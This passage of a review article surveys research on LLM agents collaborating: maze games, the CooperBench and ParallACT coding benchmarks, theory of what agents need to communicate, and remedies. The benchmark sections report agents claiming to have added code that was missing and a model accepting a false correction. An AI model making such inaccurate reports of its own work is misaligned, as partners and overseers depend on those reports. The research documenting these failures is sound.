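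Early failure may also partly explain low grounding scores, because a pair that steps into a wall after a few messages has had little time to share maps or plan. The games in which the two models swapped who spoke first are better evidence that poor grounding causes failure, although the models' opening messages also differ in other ways.

### Disagreements in the maze games

The agents disagreed in about half of the labelled games. Some disputes were factual, about what was in a cell or whether a move was legal. Others were about notation or strategy.

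The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower for identical pairs than for mixed pairs. If a mixed pair disagreed in half of its games, a comparable identical pair would disagree in about 38%. Davidson and colleagues conclude that identical pairs argue less often but about the same things. Their figures support this for notation and strategy, which came up about equally often in both kinds of pair when they disagreed. But even among games with a disagreement, the odds of a factual dispute were 34% lower for identical pairs.

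Stronger models argued more about notation and strategy. When a strong model replied to the opening message, the odds that a disagreement was of this kind were 61% higher than when a medium-strength model replied. Pairs seemed to disagree less overall when a weak model opened, though this could be chance.

A lack of disagreement can mean that nobody is checking. In one game, Grok 3 mini proposed a correct move and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected. Grok 3 mini noticed the confusion, reviewed the map information each of them had and asked whether Gemini agreed. Gemini saw its mistake and they carried on, much as the Glasgow players did after a repair. In another game, Gemini misread its own map and then tried to correct GPT-4.1, which had just shared its map. GPT-4.1 accepted the false correction, though it suggested being careful.

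### Three causes in failed coding runs

Before the tests on split maps and split code, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) listed 14 types of failure in systems of several agents. They fall into three areas: the design of the system, agents working at cross purposes, and the checking of results. CooperBench mostly concerns agents working at cross purposes, because its two agents have equal roles and a separate program tests the result.

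Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand, reading the messages, the merged code and the labels a model had given each run. They assigned each run one main cause.

| Cause | What went wrong | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | One agent clearly described its work, but its partner acted as if that work wasn't happening | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% |
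| Communication | The agents failed to exchange information they needed | 26% |

In the researchers' example of an expectation failure, one agent said it would edit a file of prompts and call a function that its partner was writing. The partner said where it would put the related code. The first agent still worked as if its partner's code wouldn't be there, and the merge failed.

In another run, this broke the merged program. One agent told its partner that it had renamed the function `edit_file` to `edit_files` and that the new version handled several files at once. The partner replied that it would keep using the `edit_file` function it could see in its own copy. After the merge, code that expected a single file name received a list of files, and the program looked for a file that didn't exist.

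Broken commitments can be harder for a partner to notice. One agent promised to add two settings, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, and later reported that both were in place. The merged code had only `fallback_processor`, so the tests failed when they used `max_batch_size`. The partner couldn't check the report because each agent worked in a private copy of the code.

When a line that an agent promised is missing from the merged program, the agent may never have written it, or the small model that rewrites conflicting lines during a merge may have dropped it. Khatua and colleagues had each agent's patch, which would show whether the agent wrote the line, but their published example shows only the merged result.

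The typical communication failure is an unanswered question. One agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got a reply, so both continued without a decision. In another run, the agents sent no messages, and the program crashed because two files in their merged code depended on each other during loading.

The percentages are rough because they correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs. Expectation failures were probably common, but the order of the other two causes could easily be due to chance. The three shares add up to 100%, so they exclude runs that failed only because an agent wrote faulty code. There must have been many of those, since even the best lone agents failed about half the tasks, so the percentages are best read as shares of coordination failures.

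Someone who reads only failed runs also can't tell whether agents break promises just as often when they succeed. If they do, broken promises can't explain much of the failure. Khatua and colleagues describe some successful runs, in which the agents agreed on who would do what, divided a file by line numbers or settled on one of two detailed plans. They found this behaviour largely absent from the failed runs, but they don't report how often it occurred in either the successful or the failed ones.

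### Repetition, unanswered questions and false claims

To go beyond 50 runs, Khatua and colleagues had GPT-5 label the visible symptoms in all the failed runs, using a list of ten that includes duplicated work, incompatible designs, unanswered questions and claims that the partner can't check. Human experts agreed with GPT-5's label in 48 of 50 runs. This is good evidence that GPT-5 applied the definitions as intended, but a symptom can appear in a failed run without causing the failure.

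Repetition had a frequency of 14.7%. In one run, an agent reported twice that it had added a type for web addresses at lines 72 to 77 of the same file. The second report did little direct harm, but repeated updates use up actions and can make an important message easier to miss.

False claims do more damage because the partner may build on them. One example is the wrong default value in the `groupby` task, which the partner could have caught from a single message because it had chosen the correct value itself.

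The researchers also used a language model as a separate detector for repetition, unanswered questions and false claims. It had to support each label with at least two exact quotes, give each conversation at most one label, and leave out any problem without strong evidence. These rules should keep false alarms low, but they probably also make the detector undercount. For example, a conversation with both an unanswered question and a false claim counts only once.

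### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

Messages in CooperBench mostly reduced merge conflicts without raising joint success. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement on where to edit from agreement on what to build. Two agents can avoid a merge conflict by claiming different lines, but their code also has to use the same names, values and formats. In the `groupby` task, the agents agreed on where to edit but not on what to build.

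Conversations in runs without merge conflicts had more of the planning and detail that agents need to agree on where to edit. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs when an agent gave a plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. Runs without conflicts also averaged more mentions of line numbers (32.6, compared with 22.5) and file paths (13.1, compared with 10.0). They had about two plans for every question, while runs with conflicts had 1.3.

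The link between early plans and fewer conflicts held at almost every level of task difficulty, so it doesn't just reflect easier tasks. It could still partly reflect differences between models, because the models that communicated most also had the largest reductions in conflicts. The researchers don't report whether the link holds within a single model. They suggest that questions are a symptom of trouble rather than a cause, which seems right. The ratio therefore doesn't show that agents should ask fewer questions, especially since unanswered questions are one of the main problems.

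Agents may fail to coordinate even when they share a design. In a task on loading images, both agents agreed that the program should first correct an image's rotation and then crop it. Their code merged without conflicts, as they expected, but neither agent checked that both steps existed. The merged program contained only the cropping step, so images came out with the wrong dimensions.

In ParallACT, the benchmark in which agents serve different developers, the balance between the two problems depends on the task. Mediratta and colleagues read every failed run by Claude Opus 4.8 in the single-agent and parallel conditions. In 53% of the parallel failures on complementary tasks, where two pieces of code have to fit together, the pieces merged without trouble but used different names or data formats. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, where both requests change the same code, each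 patch worked alone but no merge of the two did. Of those runs, 98% had a merge conflict. Agreeing where to edit was therefore still a serious problem for a 2026 model when both requests involved the same function.

Ordinary coding errors were a much less important cause of failure when agents worked in parallel than when one agent worked alone. When a single agent given both requests failed, the cause was nearly always an error in its own code, such as returning the wrong value or changing the wrong function.

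### Messages that agents read too late

Mediratta and colleagues also studied the messages that pairs of Opus 4.8 exchanged. They recorded when each agent read its messages and had Claude Sonnet 5 label the content without seeing whether the run had succeeded. One of the researchers labelled 30 conversations independently and agreed with Sonnet on 90% of them.

| | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
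|---|---|---|
| Agents that sent a message before they started editing | 79% | 88% |
| Messages the partner read before it started editing | 21% | 23% |
| Messages the partner read at any point | 67% | 68% |
| Messages that arrived after the partner had finished | 29% | 27% |
| Conversations about the code that both requests affected | 88% | 76% |
| Conversations that reached a concrete agreement | 59% | 74% |

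The agents usually messaged each other early and about the right topic, but then began editing without waiting for a reply. They mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. About a third of the messages were never read, apparently because nearly all of those arrived too late. In the table, 33% of messages on contradictory tasks went unread, and 29% arrived after the partner had finished and could no longer read them. Agents eventually read almost everything that arrived before they finished, though often after they had made their main decisions.

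The harness contributed to this, because an agent in ParallACT has to run a command to see its messages. In CooperBench, a new message appears automatically in the partner's next prompt, so unread messages can't explain the runs in which an agent ignored what its partner was doing.

Runs in which the agents reached a concrete agreement succeeded somewhat more often. On contradictory tasks, 36% of runs with an agreement succeeded, compared with 24% of those without. On complementary tasks, the figures were 75% and 57%. Easier tasks may make both agreement and success more likely, so the agreements may explain only part of these differences.

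On contradictory tasks, 61% of the runs with an agreement still had a merge conflict, and only 19% of those succeeded. If these figures cover the same runs as the 36% above, then agreements that avoided a conflict led to success about 63% of the time:

(0.36 − 0.61 × 0.19) / 0.39 ≈ 0.63

That is about as good as the 62% solved by one agent working with both requests. So the agents' agreements seem to have been sound in many cases, but the agents had trouble carrying them out in two separate copies of the code.

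Sometimes both agents implemented the agreed design in the same function, with small differences in variable names, quotation marks or the order of imports. In other runs, each left the other to combine the code, or both avoided the difficult part. Agents need to agree on who will write the code as well as on its design. Mediratta and colleagues point out that the agents often tried to keep their agreements and failed anyway, which differs from the broken promises in CooperBench.

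When each agent received its partner's request word for word, the agents assigned an owner to the disputed code in 85% of the conversations on contradictory tasks. Merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one, but there were only 48 conversations, so the 29% comes from about seven runs. In 15% of the conversations, one agent wrote both features while the other withdrew. That works well enough for two small requests, but it loses the benefit of having two agents.

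The messages in ParallACT were more relevant than those in CooperBench, which Khatua and colleagues describe as often vague, badly timed and inaccurate. Opus 4.8 is newer than any model in their January test, so the difference may reflect real progress. But the tasks, instructions and labelling methods also differed, and ParallACT's message analysis covers only one model.

### Training, trust and keeping track of a partner

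The transcripts show what the agents did wrong, but not why they are prone to these mistakes. Davidson and colleagues blame training, arguing that models trained mostly to help one person at a time don't reliably learn to collaborate. For example, a habit of agreeing with users might explain why GPT-4.1 accepted Gemini's false correction. Telling the agents that messages came from another agent may have limited that habit, but the researchers ran no games without this notice.

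None of the three papers tests the training explanation, which would require training the same model in different ways and comparing the results. The explanation also doesn't easily account for GPT-5, which OpenAI built as an assistant too but which had almost no collaboration gap in the 6×6 mazes. OpenAI may also have trained it to work with other agents. If not, ordinary training can produce good collaboration, at least on a simple task.

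Khatua and colleagues suggest a more specific problem with training, which they call the "trust paradox". Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't verify, since users may try to mislead them. But two agents with private copies of a program constantly have to rely on such claims. If one agent reports that it has added a function, its partner may fail to find the function in its own copy and carry on as if it didn't exist.

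This could explain some of the expectation failures, but the researchers present it as an untested hypothesis. Their examples also include the opposite mistake, in which an agent believed a false report and built on it. Pairs of the newer GPT-5.5 did much better on CooperBench when they could fetch each other's code, which would make sense if they distrusted each other's messages. But the code also contains exact names and values that a message may leave out, so the improvement doesn't show that distrust was the problem. A better test would give agents the same facts once as a partner's claim and once as a report from a tool that had checked the code.

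The remaining explanation is that agents are bad at keeping track of what a partner knows, has changed and is trying to do. Khatua and colleagues infer this mainly from the failures they read in the transcripts. Their reasoning is a bit circular, because they observe that agents act as if a partner's work doesn't exist and explain this by the agents' poor grasp of that work.

In ParallACT, pairs of Opus 4.8 did much better on contradictory tasks when each agent received its partner's request. This suggests that the agents otherwise didn't know their partner's goal and could use that information once they had it, though the instructions in that condition also differed in other ways. The result doesn't show how well agents keep track of a partner's changes during the work.

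The hand-offs, in which one agent continues from another's finished code, give some evidence on that. The second agent could see all the changes and knew that another agent had made them, so it didn't have to trust a message. On contradictory tasks it still removed at least half of its predecessor's new lines in 23% of hand-offs, compared with 5% on complementary tasks. When this happened, the first agent's feature passed its tests in 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise. Despite seeing the code, the second agent often seemed to misjudge its purpose, a mistake its instructions may have encouraged.

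## Theory: what agents with different information need to tell each other

Suppose one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the customer received. There are two types, equally common, and knowing which was ordered gives no clue to which was received. If the agents tell each other the types, they know whether the delivery was right. If each agent can report only how likely it thinks a match is, both report 50%, because whichever type an agent has seen, the other connector is equally likely to be either type. Both reports are correct, but exchanging them doesn't tell the agents whether the delivery was right.

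The example comes from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026). Even perfect reasoners would fail here, because their reports leave out the types, which they need to find the answer. If the agents could send the types and still got the answer wrong, their own reasoning or communication would be at fault. A score alone can't distinguish these two cases, so Chu and Shen work out the best result that each way of communicating allows and compare real agents with it.

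They distinguish three requirements for communication. Sufficiency means the permitted messages can convey everything the decision depends on. Selection means the sender picks out and sends the relevant facts. Utilization means the receiver draws the right conclusion from them. The two reports of 50% fail on sufficiency, so smarter agents restricted to the same messages would do no better.

### Measuring what a report leaves out

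To put a number on sufficiency, Chu and Shen use log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave it 100% loses nothing, and one who gave it 50% loses 0.69. The information lost by reporting only probabilities is

reporting loss = lowest expected log loss from the reports − lowest expected log loss from the facts

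For the connectors this is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69, or exactly one bit, which is the whole answer to a yes-or-no question.

The reporting loss can't be negative, because agents write their reports from the facts and can't add information about the answer. Tran and Kiela (2026) use the same principle in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* to argue that an ideal lone agent with all the information does at least as well as any team. So when a real team beats the solo baseline, as some did in the planning tasks of Wang and colleagues, the lone agent can't have been making full use of its information.

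The reporting loss can also be zero. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, three agents judge whether a machine is faulty. All three see the result of a shared inspection, and each has a private sensor reading that is right 70% of the time. Suppose the inspection is right 75% of the time, faulty and sound machines are equally common, and the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault. The inspection alone makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1. Each agent's sensor reading multiplies those odds by 7/3, so each agent arrives at odds of 7 to 1, or an 87.5% probability of a fault.

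Averaging the three reports gives 87.5%, which is too low because it ignores the fact that three separate sensors agree. Multiplying the odds gives 343 to 1, which is too high because it counts the inspection three times. The correct method multiplies the odds and then divides out the two extra inspections:

7 × 7 × 7 / (3 × 3) ≈ 38 to 1, or 97.4%

Someone who had seen all the readings would get the same figure, because the sensors make their mistakes independently. Two Qwen models reported probabilities accurate enough for the method to give the right answer for all 32 combinations of readings that Chu and Shen tried.

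They also tried a longer version of the connector task, in which a product had to match an order's connector type and meet its requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications gave all 60. If each property has two equally common values, 46 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product are incompatible, so an agent that always answered "no" would do about as well as the combined probabilities. The Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the errors came from limiting the agents to sending probabilities.

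Chu and Shen built nine versions of a task with different reporting losses. For the larger Qwen model, the extra loss from combining probabilities was within 0.02 of the predicted figure in all nine. The smaller model's extra loss was further from the prediction because the model also made mistakes in its probabilities and in reading the full facts.

### Asking before answering

Agents that send facts instead of probabilities have to choose which facts to send. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a manual that lists *K* error codes with a yes or no beside each. The other agent knows which code the machine is showing, and the two agents need the answer for that code.

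If the agent with the manual has to speak without knowing the code, it must send the whole table to be sure of including the right entry. That takes about *K* bits. If the other agent names the code first, that message takes log₂ *K* bits (rounded up) and the answer takes one. With 64 codes, the total is 7 bits instead of 64, and with 1,024 codes it is 11 instead of 1,024.

In the experiment, the agents had 64 tokens for all their messages, and the manuals had 16 or 64 entries. When the code came first, both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly. When a simple program sent as many entries as would fit, which was seven, they answered 74 correctly. The right entry was among those seven 29 times, so most of the other correct answers were lucky guesses. When everyone knew the code from the start, both methods answered all 100 correctly.

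The limit of 74 comes from that message format, which labelled each entry (for example, "E017=1"), not from the 64 tokens. When the program instead packed the table into a string of digits in an order both sides knew, even the 64-entry table fitted, and the larger model got all 50 questions in that test right without anyone asking first.

The models also made mistakes that no limit forced on them. When the larger Qwen model chose the entries itself, without knowing the code, it sent about five on average, although seven would have fitted. Its instructions had suggested five at most, so the harness was partly responsible. Gemma, a small model from Google, did worse at asking. In 32 of 50 exchanges, the agent that knew the code failed to pass it on, nearly always because it sent an empty message. The answer was correct in all 16 exchanges where both the code and the right entry reached the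 final reader, so Gemma's problem was selecting what to send.

Utilization can fail too. A packed table of 1,024 entries fits into about 250 tokens, and in one test the larger Qwen model received the whole table together with the code but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. With eight times the reasoning allowance, it answered all 25 correctly, so it could read the table but needed more reasoning to do so. Asking first also gave 25 correct answers, with only 28 tokens of messages, but the models processed about eight times as many tokens in total as they did when reading the packed table with the smaller allowance.

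### A chain of clues

Shi and colleagues study a situation in which probabilities work much better than they do for connectors. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have to choose between action 1 and action 0. The facts are a series of bits, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. With three bits, Alice knows *b*₁ and *b*₃ and Bob knows *b*₂. The probability that action 1 is correct is

*p* = 0.5 + 0.20 *b*₁ + 0.15 *b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10 *b*₁*b*₂*b*₃

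Each term multiplies in one more bit, so a bit is useful only to someone who knows all the earlier ones. Shi and colleagues call this a chained parity, because the product of the bits depends only on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. They mean it as a simple model of reasoning in which every step builds on the last.

Let the bits be +1, −1 and +1. The products are then +1, −1 and −1, so

*p* = 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45

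Action 0 is therefore the better choice. Suppose the agents take turns and each message is the sender's honest probability for action 1.

1. Alice knows *b*₁ = +1. The other two terms contain Bob's bit, which is as likely to be +1 as −1, so they average out to zero. She sends 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.70.
2. Bob knows that Alice would have sent 0.30 if *b*₁ had been −1, so 0.70 tells him that it is +1. His own bit is −1, which makes the second term −0.15. The last term contains a bit he doesn't know and averages out. He sends 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55.
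3. Alice knows that Bob would have sent 0.85 if *b*₂ had been +1, so it must be −1. She can now work out the last term, which is −0.10, and sends 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45.

The agents end on action 0, as they would with all the facts. Now suppose each message is only the action the sender thinks best. Alice starts at 0.70 and sends 1. Bob learns that *b*₁ is +1, calculates 0.55 and also sends 1. But he would also have sent 1 if he had calculated 0.85, so Alice learns nothing about his bit and stays at 0.70.

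| Message | Sender | Sending probabilities | Sending actions (sender's private estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.70 | 1 (0.70) |
| 2 | Bob | 0.55 | 1 (0.55) |
| 3 | Alice | 0.45 | 1 (0.70) |
| Final choice | | 0, the better action | 1, the worse action |

Shi and colleagues prove two theorems about chains of any length. The one about probabilities assumes that the weights are positive and that every combination of the products so far gives a different total, so a partner can work out the combination from the number. Each message then incorporates one more bit, and the last message equals the probability that someone with all the facts would give. The expected squared distance from that probability is the sum of the squares of the weights still to come. In the example, it falls from 0.0325 after one message to 0.01 after two and zero after three.

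The other theorem shows that when agents exchange actions and the first weight is larger than the second, every message repeats what the first bit implies, however long the agents talk. Shi and colleagues also trained small neural networks on a 30-bit version of the task. The networks' error followed the predicted curve over five rounds when they exchanged probabilities and, also as predicted, stopped falling when they exchanged actions.

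With these three weights, the agents that send actions end on the worse action a quarter of the time. This lowers their accuracy only slightly, because the choice is always close in those cases. Averaged over all the possible bits, sending probabilities leads to the correct action 72.5% of the time, compared with 70% for sending actions.

The actions fail because each message has to be the sender's honest best action, which loses information, and not because the messages are too short. If Alice and Bob had agreed that his message would stand for his bit, a single 1 or 0 from Bob would have told Alice everything she lacked. The probabilities are less compact than they look. After *k* messages, the number has to distinguish 2^*k* combinations, so it needs at least *k* bits, and in a long chain it becomes a way of writing out the bits themselves.

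### Calibration and biased reports

The argument so far works only if agents report exactly the right probability, which language models often don't. Calibration is a weaker requirement. An agent is calibrated if events to which it assigns a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

In a conversation, the listener has also heard the previous message. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, therefore define conversation calibration, which requires a report to stay correct when we sort the occasions by the partner's last report as well. If *r*ₖ is the report in round *k*, then

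Pr(action 1 is correct | *r*ₖ, *r*ₖ₋₁) = *r*ₖ

For example, when Bob reports 55% after Alice has reported 70%, action 1 must be correct on 55% of such occasions. Perfect reasoners always meet this condition if they know how likely each case is. Much simpler forecasters can meet it too, because it involves only the last two reports, not the whole conversation.

Collina and colleagues prove that two forecasters who meet this condition will come to agree, and that their final forecasts will be more accurate than either one's first. On all but a fraction *δ* of occasions, their forecasts come within *ε* of each other after at most 1/(*ε*²*δ*) messages. This bound is loose, allowing up to 1,000 messages for forecasts to come within 0.1 of each other on 90% of occasions.

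Shi and colleagues consider two kinds of bias. An agent may overstate or understate its confidence, and it may lean towards whatever its partner has just said. If *p*ₖ is the honest probability and the previous report was honest, the biased report is

*r*ₖ = 0.5 + *c*(*p*ₖ − 0.5) + *λ*(*p*ₖ₋₁ − 0.5)

Here *c* is the agent's confidence, with 1 being correct, and *λ* is how strongly it leans towards its partner. Suppose that Bob has *c* = 0.6 and *λ* = 1 in the example above. Instead of 0.55 he sends

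0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.73

Alice expects either 0.55 or 0.85. If she takes the report at face value and picks the nearer figure, 0.85, she concludes that Bob's bit is +1 and calculates a probability of 0.95 for the worse action.

Bob's report still reveals his bit, however, because he would have sent 0.91 if the bit had been +1. Records of earlier conversations would show that after Alice sends 0.70, action 1 is correct 55% of the time when Bob sends 0.73 and 85% of the time when he sends 0.91. A program trained on these records can replace 0.73 with 0.55 before Alice sees it. In general, the program needs the previous report as well as the current one, because the size of the lean depends on what the partner said.

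Shi and colleagues prove that this repair works for any positive *c* and any *λ*, and more generally whenever different honest probabilities still lead to different reports. It fails if *c* is zero, because Bob would then echo Alice and send 0.70 whatever his bit was, and no correction could recover the bit. The repair also needs a stock of past cases with known answers and a bias that stays the same. Shi and colleagues have also tried it on mazes.

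### When probabilities are enough

Chu and Shen show that sharing exact probabilities can fail completely, while Shi and colleagues show that it can recover all the information. Both results hold because they concern different kinds of information. The connector task is a chained parity whose first weight is zero. If the two connector types are +1 and −1, the connectors match when *b*₁*b*₂ = +1, so only the second weight matters. Alice's first report is therefore always 0.50, Bob learns nothing from it, and the chain of updates never starts. Shi and colleagues exclude this case by requiring positive weights.

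A very small weight is enough to change the result. With a weight of 0.01 on Alice's bit and 0.48 on Bob's, Alice first reports either 0.51 or 0.49. Bob can infer her bit from that report, and if it is +1, he answers with 0.99 or 0.03. But if Alice rounds to the nearest 5%, she reports 0.50 in both cases, and Bob can't infer her bit, as in the connectors example. Even when exchanging probabilities is enough in theory, it may require more precision than an agent provides.

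A report that the connectors have a 50% chance of matching also passes every calibration test, because they do match half the time when the partner says 50%. But they match half the time overall, so calibration makes this report trustworthy without making it informative.

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem as a question about agreement. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfect reasoners who start from the same assumptions and know each other's current estimates can't go on disagreeing. But they can agree on something useless. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an example with the same structure as the connectors, in which both reasoners immediately say 50% and have nothing left to discuss.

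They attribute this to the two facts being complements, meaning that each is worth more to someone who already has the other. Facts are substitutes when knowing one makes the other less valuable, as with the readings of two thermometers in the same room. Frongillo and colleagues prove that under a strict form of substitutes, perfect reasoners who nearly agree are also close to the answer they would give if they pooled all their information.

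The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the chained parity, Bob's bit is useless to him until he knows Alice's, so the facts aren't substitutes, but exchanging probabilities still recovers everything. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that comes closer to explaining this. Whenever the combined information would beat a constant guess, at least one agent must be able to beat that guess with its own information, if only slightly. If that holds throughout, exchanging predictions is enough to match the best predictor, within a chosen class, that uses both agents' information. In the chain, each report makes the next bit useful to its owner. With the connectors, neither agent can improve on 50% at any point.

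More conversation doesn't help a pair stuck like this. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that, in its simplest form, gives each of two agents a random digit and asks for the last digit of the sum. All ten answers look equally likely to each agent, so a slightly larger prize for a correct 0 makes both prefer that answer. They agree immediately and keep agreeing for as long as they talk, but they are right one time in ten. If either agent sent its digit, the other would know the answer.

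Sending every fact avoids all this, but it may take far more messages than the decision requires. Agents could try to work out a short format for themselves, but Bedaywi and colleagues show that this can be very hard. Suppose two agents each know one station on a rail network. The stations are either the same or directly connected, and the agents have to find out which. If someone has coloured the stations so that connected ones always differ, one agent can send just its station's colour, and the other can tell whether the stations are the same. With four colours, that takes two bits, plus one for the reply. But colouring a large network with few colours is hard, and no known method does it efficiently in general.

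Bedaywi and colleagues also show that if a short format exists and the agents can accept a slightly worse result, a program can efficiently find a workable format. This format can be exponentially longer than the shortest one, but its length doesn't depend on how many facts the agents might hold. Agents that send more than necessary may therefore be making a sensible choice.

### From perfect reasoners to real agents

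Theory helps classify the failures in the earlier experiments. In a 6×6 maze, each agent is missing about 18 cells, which its partner can supply as 18 yes-or-no facts in a single message. Davidson and colleagues allowed 50 messages of free text, so two perfect reasoners with a shared notation would have had no collaboration gap. The measured gaps therefore came from the agents rather than from the limit on messages. In HiddenBench, scores jumped once every agent disclosed all it knew, so the main failure was in choosing what to share.

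The ParallACT agents that worked unaware of each other had no way to communicate, so even perfect programmers could have clashed in their place. Receiving the partner's request helped pairs in ParallACT. This is like hearing a question before answering it, because an agent that knows what its partner is trying to do can tell which of its own decisions the partner needs to hear about.

The theory assumes that the agents share a vocabulary. When one agent sends "E017=1", both know what the code and the number stand for, and the packed table works only because both know the order of its entries. The Grok 3 agents that read (1,2) as different cells had a sufficient channel and sent relevant facts, but the receiver understood those facts differently from the sender.

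The models also assume that everyone knows how likely each case is and which kinds of facts the partner holds. A perfect reasoner needs this knowledge to work out that 0.70 means *b*₁ = +1. The village leaders in HiddenBench didn't know which of their facts were private, and a programmer can't list in advance everything a partner might change.

In these models, every message arrives in time and the conversation ends in a single choice. Two coding agents, each working in a separate copy of the program, make many choices and often read a message only after making the decision it concerned. They also exchange promises about what they will do later, and a promise can become false after the partner has received and understood it.

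## Experiments that try to close the gap

Researchers have tried to help agents work together by changing who speaks first, what a message contains, who combines the finished pieces and what the harness checks. Nearly all of these experiments leave the models unchanged, so a better score can mean either that the agents coordinate better or only that they have less to coordinate.

### A strong model for the opening messages

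Results on the mazes had changed depending on which of the same two models spoke first, so Davidson and colleagues tried having a strong model start the game for a weak pair. In this method, which they call relay inference, o3 opens a game with a weak model on the usual 6×6 mazes. After two, four, six or eight messages, a second copy of the weak model replaces o3, and the two copies finish the game. They also tried the reverse, with two copies of the weak model starting and o3 replacing one of them. The weak models were GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each pairing played at least 100 games at each switching point.

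A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both weak models. For comparison, two copies of GPT-4.1 mini score 0.39 by weighted outcome, and GPT-4.1 mini scores 0.77 when o3 opens and stays for the whole game. o3 helped less when it stepped in after the weak models had started talking, and the later it stepped in, the less it helped.

o3's opening message helps by setting up a clear scheme for naming cells and sharing maps, which the weak models can follow even though they rarely propose one. The message can't give away the route, because o3 has seen only its own half of the map at that point. When o3 joins late, the conversation already has a format, and Davidson and colleagues think that o3's habit of copying its partner's style then hurts its performance.

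The difference may also have a simpler cause. Moves are final, and a pair can make up to seven of them in eight messages. If any of them hit a wall, the game was lost before o3 joined. Comparing only the games in which the weak pair was still on a valid route when o3 joined would show how much of the difference comes from lost games and how much from bad habits.

The opening message may not need a strong model. A program could number the rows and columns of an agent's map, add a request for the missing cells and send this as the first message of every game. If that worked as well as o3's message, the remedy would be a good template, which takes almost no compute.

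One side can use relay inference without asking the other to change anything, which is a practical advantage over most other remedies. Davidson and colleagues had in mind a developer whose agent must work with someone else's cheap model. That developer can pay for a strong model for one message and a weak one for the rest.

### Calibrated probabilities on mazes

Shi and colleagues had the agents exchange probabilities instead of conversing. Before each move, the agents took turns sending a probability for each of the four directions. After four messages, the pair made the move that the last sender rated most likely to be correct. They compared this with sending only a proposed move, testing GPT-5, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano on 30 mazes, with ten runs per maze.

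Asking for probabilities helped little by itself. Pairs of GPT-4.1 mini did slightly better than when they sent moves, and the other three models did about the same or worse. The probabilities were badly calibrated, so the researchers corrected them, as their theorems suggest, with a very small neural network trained on 100 other mazes. The network used each report and the previous one to produce a more accurate set of probabilities, which the partner then saw. After four messages per move, every model's success rate was at least twice as high as with uncorrected probabilities.

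One wrong step ends the game, so a doubled score can come from a small improvement in each move. On a ten-step route, for example, a pair that chooses correctly 70% of the time at each step would finish 2.8% of its mazes (0.70^10), while a pair that chooses correctly 75% of the time would finish 5.6% (0.75^10).

The correction also had an easy pattern to learn. Every maze starts in the top left corner and ends in the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested how much this mattered with a crude rule. Whenever an agent rated up or left as the most likely move, the rule replaced its report with 50% for down and 50% for right. With GPT-5.4-nano, the rule did about as well as the trained correction. With GPT-5, the trained correction was slightly better after several messages.

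The gain for GPT-5.4-nano therefore seems to come mostly from knowing how these mazes are laid out, so it is poor evidence that agents benefit from sharing their uncertainty. The GPT-5 result is better evidence, but the difference was small. Placing starts and goals randomly would remove the shortcut. The rule would rarely solve a maze without a model, though, because guessing between down and right at ten steps in a row succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

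Another way to get a probability is to ask the same model ten times and count its answers. For GPT-4.1 mini, this worked about as well as the trained correction but cost several times as much. For GPT-5.4-nano, it was no better than asking for probabilities directly, because the model often gave its top move far too high a probability.

### Why free conversation scored near zero

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, pairs of small models that could write freely solved almost nothing, while Davidson and colleagues found that pairs that shared their maps did better. Differences between the experiments' rules explain most of this apparent conflict.

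In the newer test, each agent sees only its partner's latest message, so an agent has to keep resending its map if it wants its partner to keep using it. The test also counts only finished mazes, whereas Davidson and colleagues linked map sharing to a score with partial credit. Their sample included much stronger models.

The agents could still have won under the harsh rules. If one agent had sent its map in the third message before a move, its partner would have had both halves when it made the choice in the fourth. GPT-5.4-nano can usually solve a maze when it sees the whole thing, so its pairs either didn't send the information they needed or failed to use it.

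Shi and colleagues conclude that sending more information doesn't always help. A few corrected numbers did help these small models more than their own prose. But the experiment didn't test having agents exchange complete maps in a fixed format, the obvious alternative to exchanging probabilities when the maps are this small.

### A lead and a shared task list

On code, the largest test of a remedy comes from the project behind CooperBench. In May 2026, CooperBench compared four arrangements on the benchmark's 652 tasks, always with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (The project's reports name no authors. But the data for this one are in CooperBench's account on the sharing site Hugging Face, and CooperBench's page there shows recent updates by a user called "arpandeepk", which matches the benchmark's first author, Arpandeep Khatua. The reports very probably come from the benchmark's own team.)

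In the structured arrangement, one agent is the lead and the other is a member. They share a task list and a scratchpad for passing code. The member writes one feature and stops. The lead writes the other feature, adds the member's patch to its own, runs the tests again and submits the result. CooperBench also ran this team without its protocol, a set of rules for keeping the task list up to date.

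| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal agents with a shared Git repository | 329 of 645 | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 362 of 652 | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
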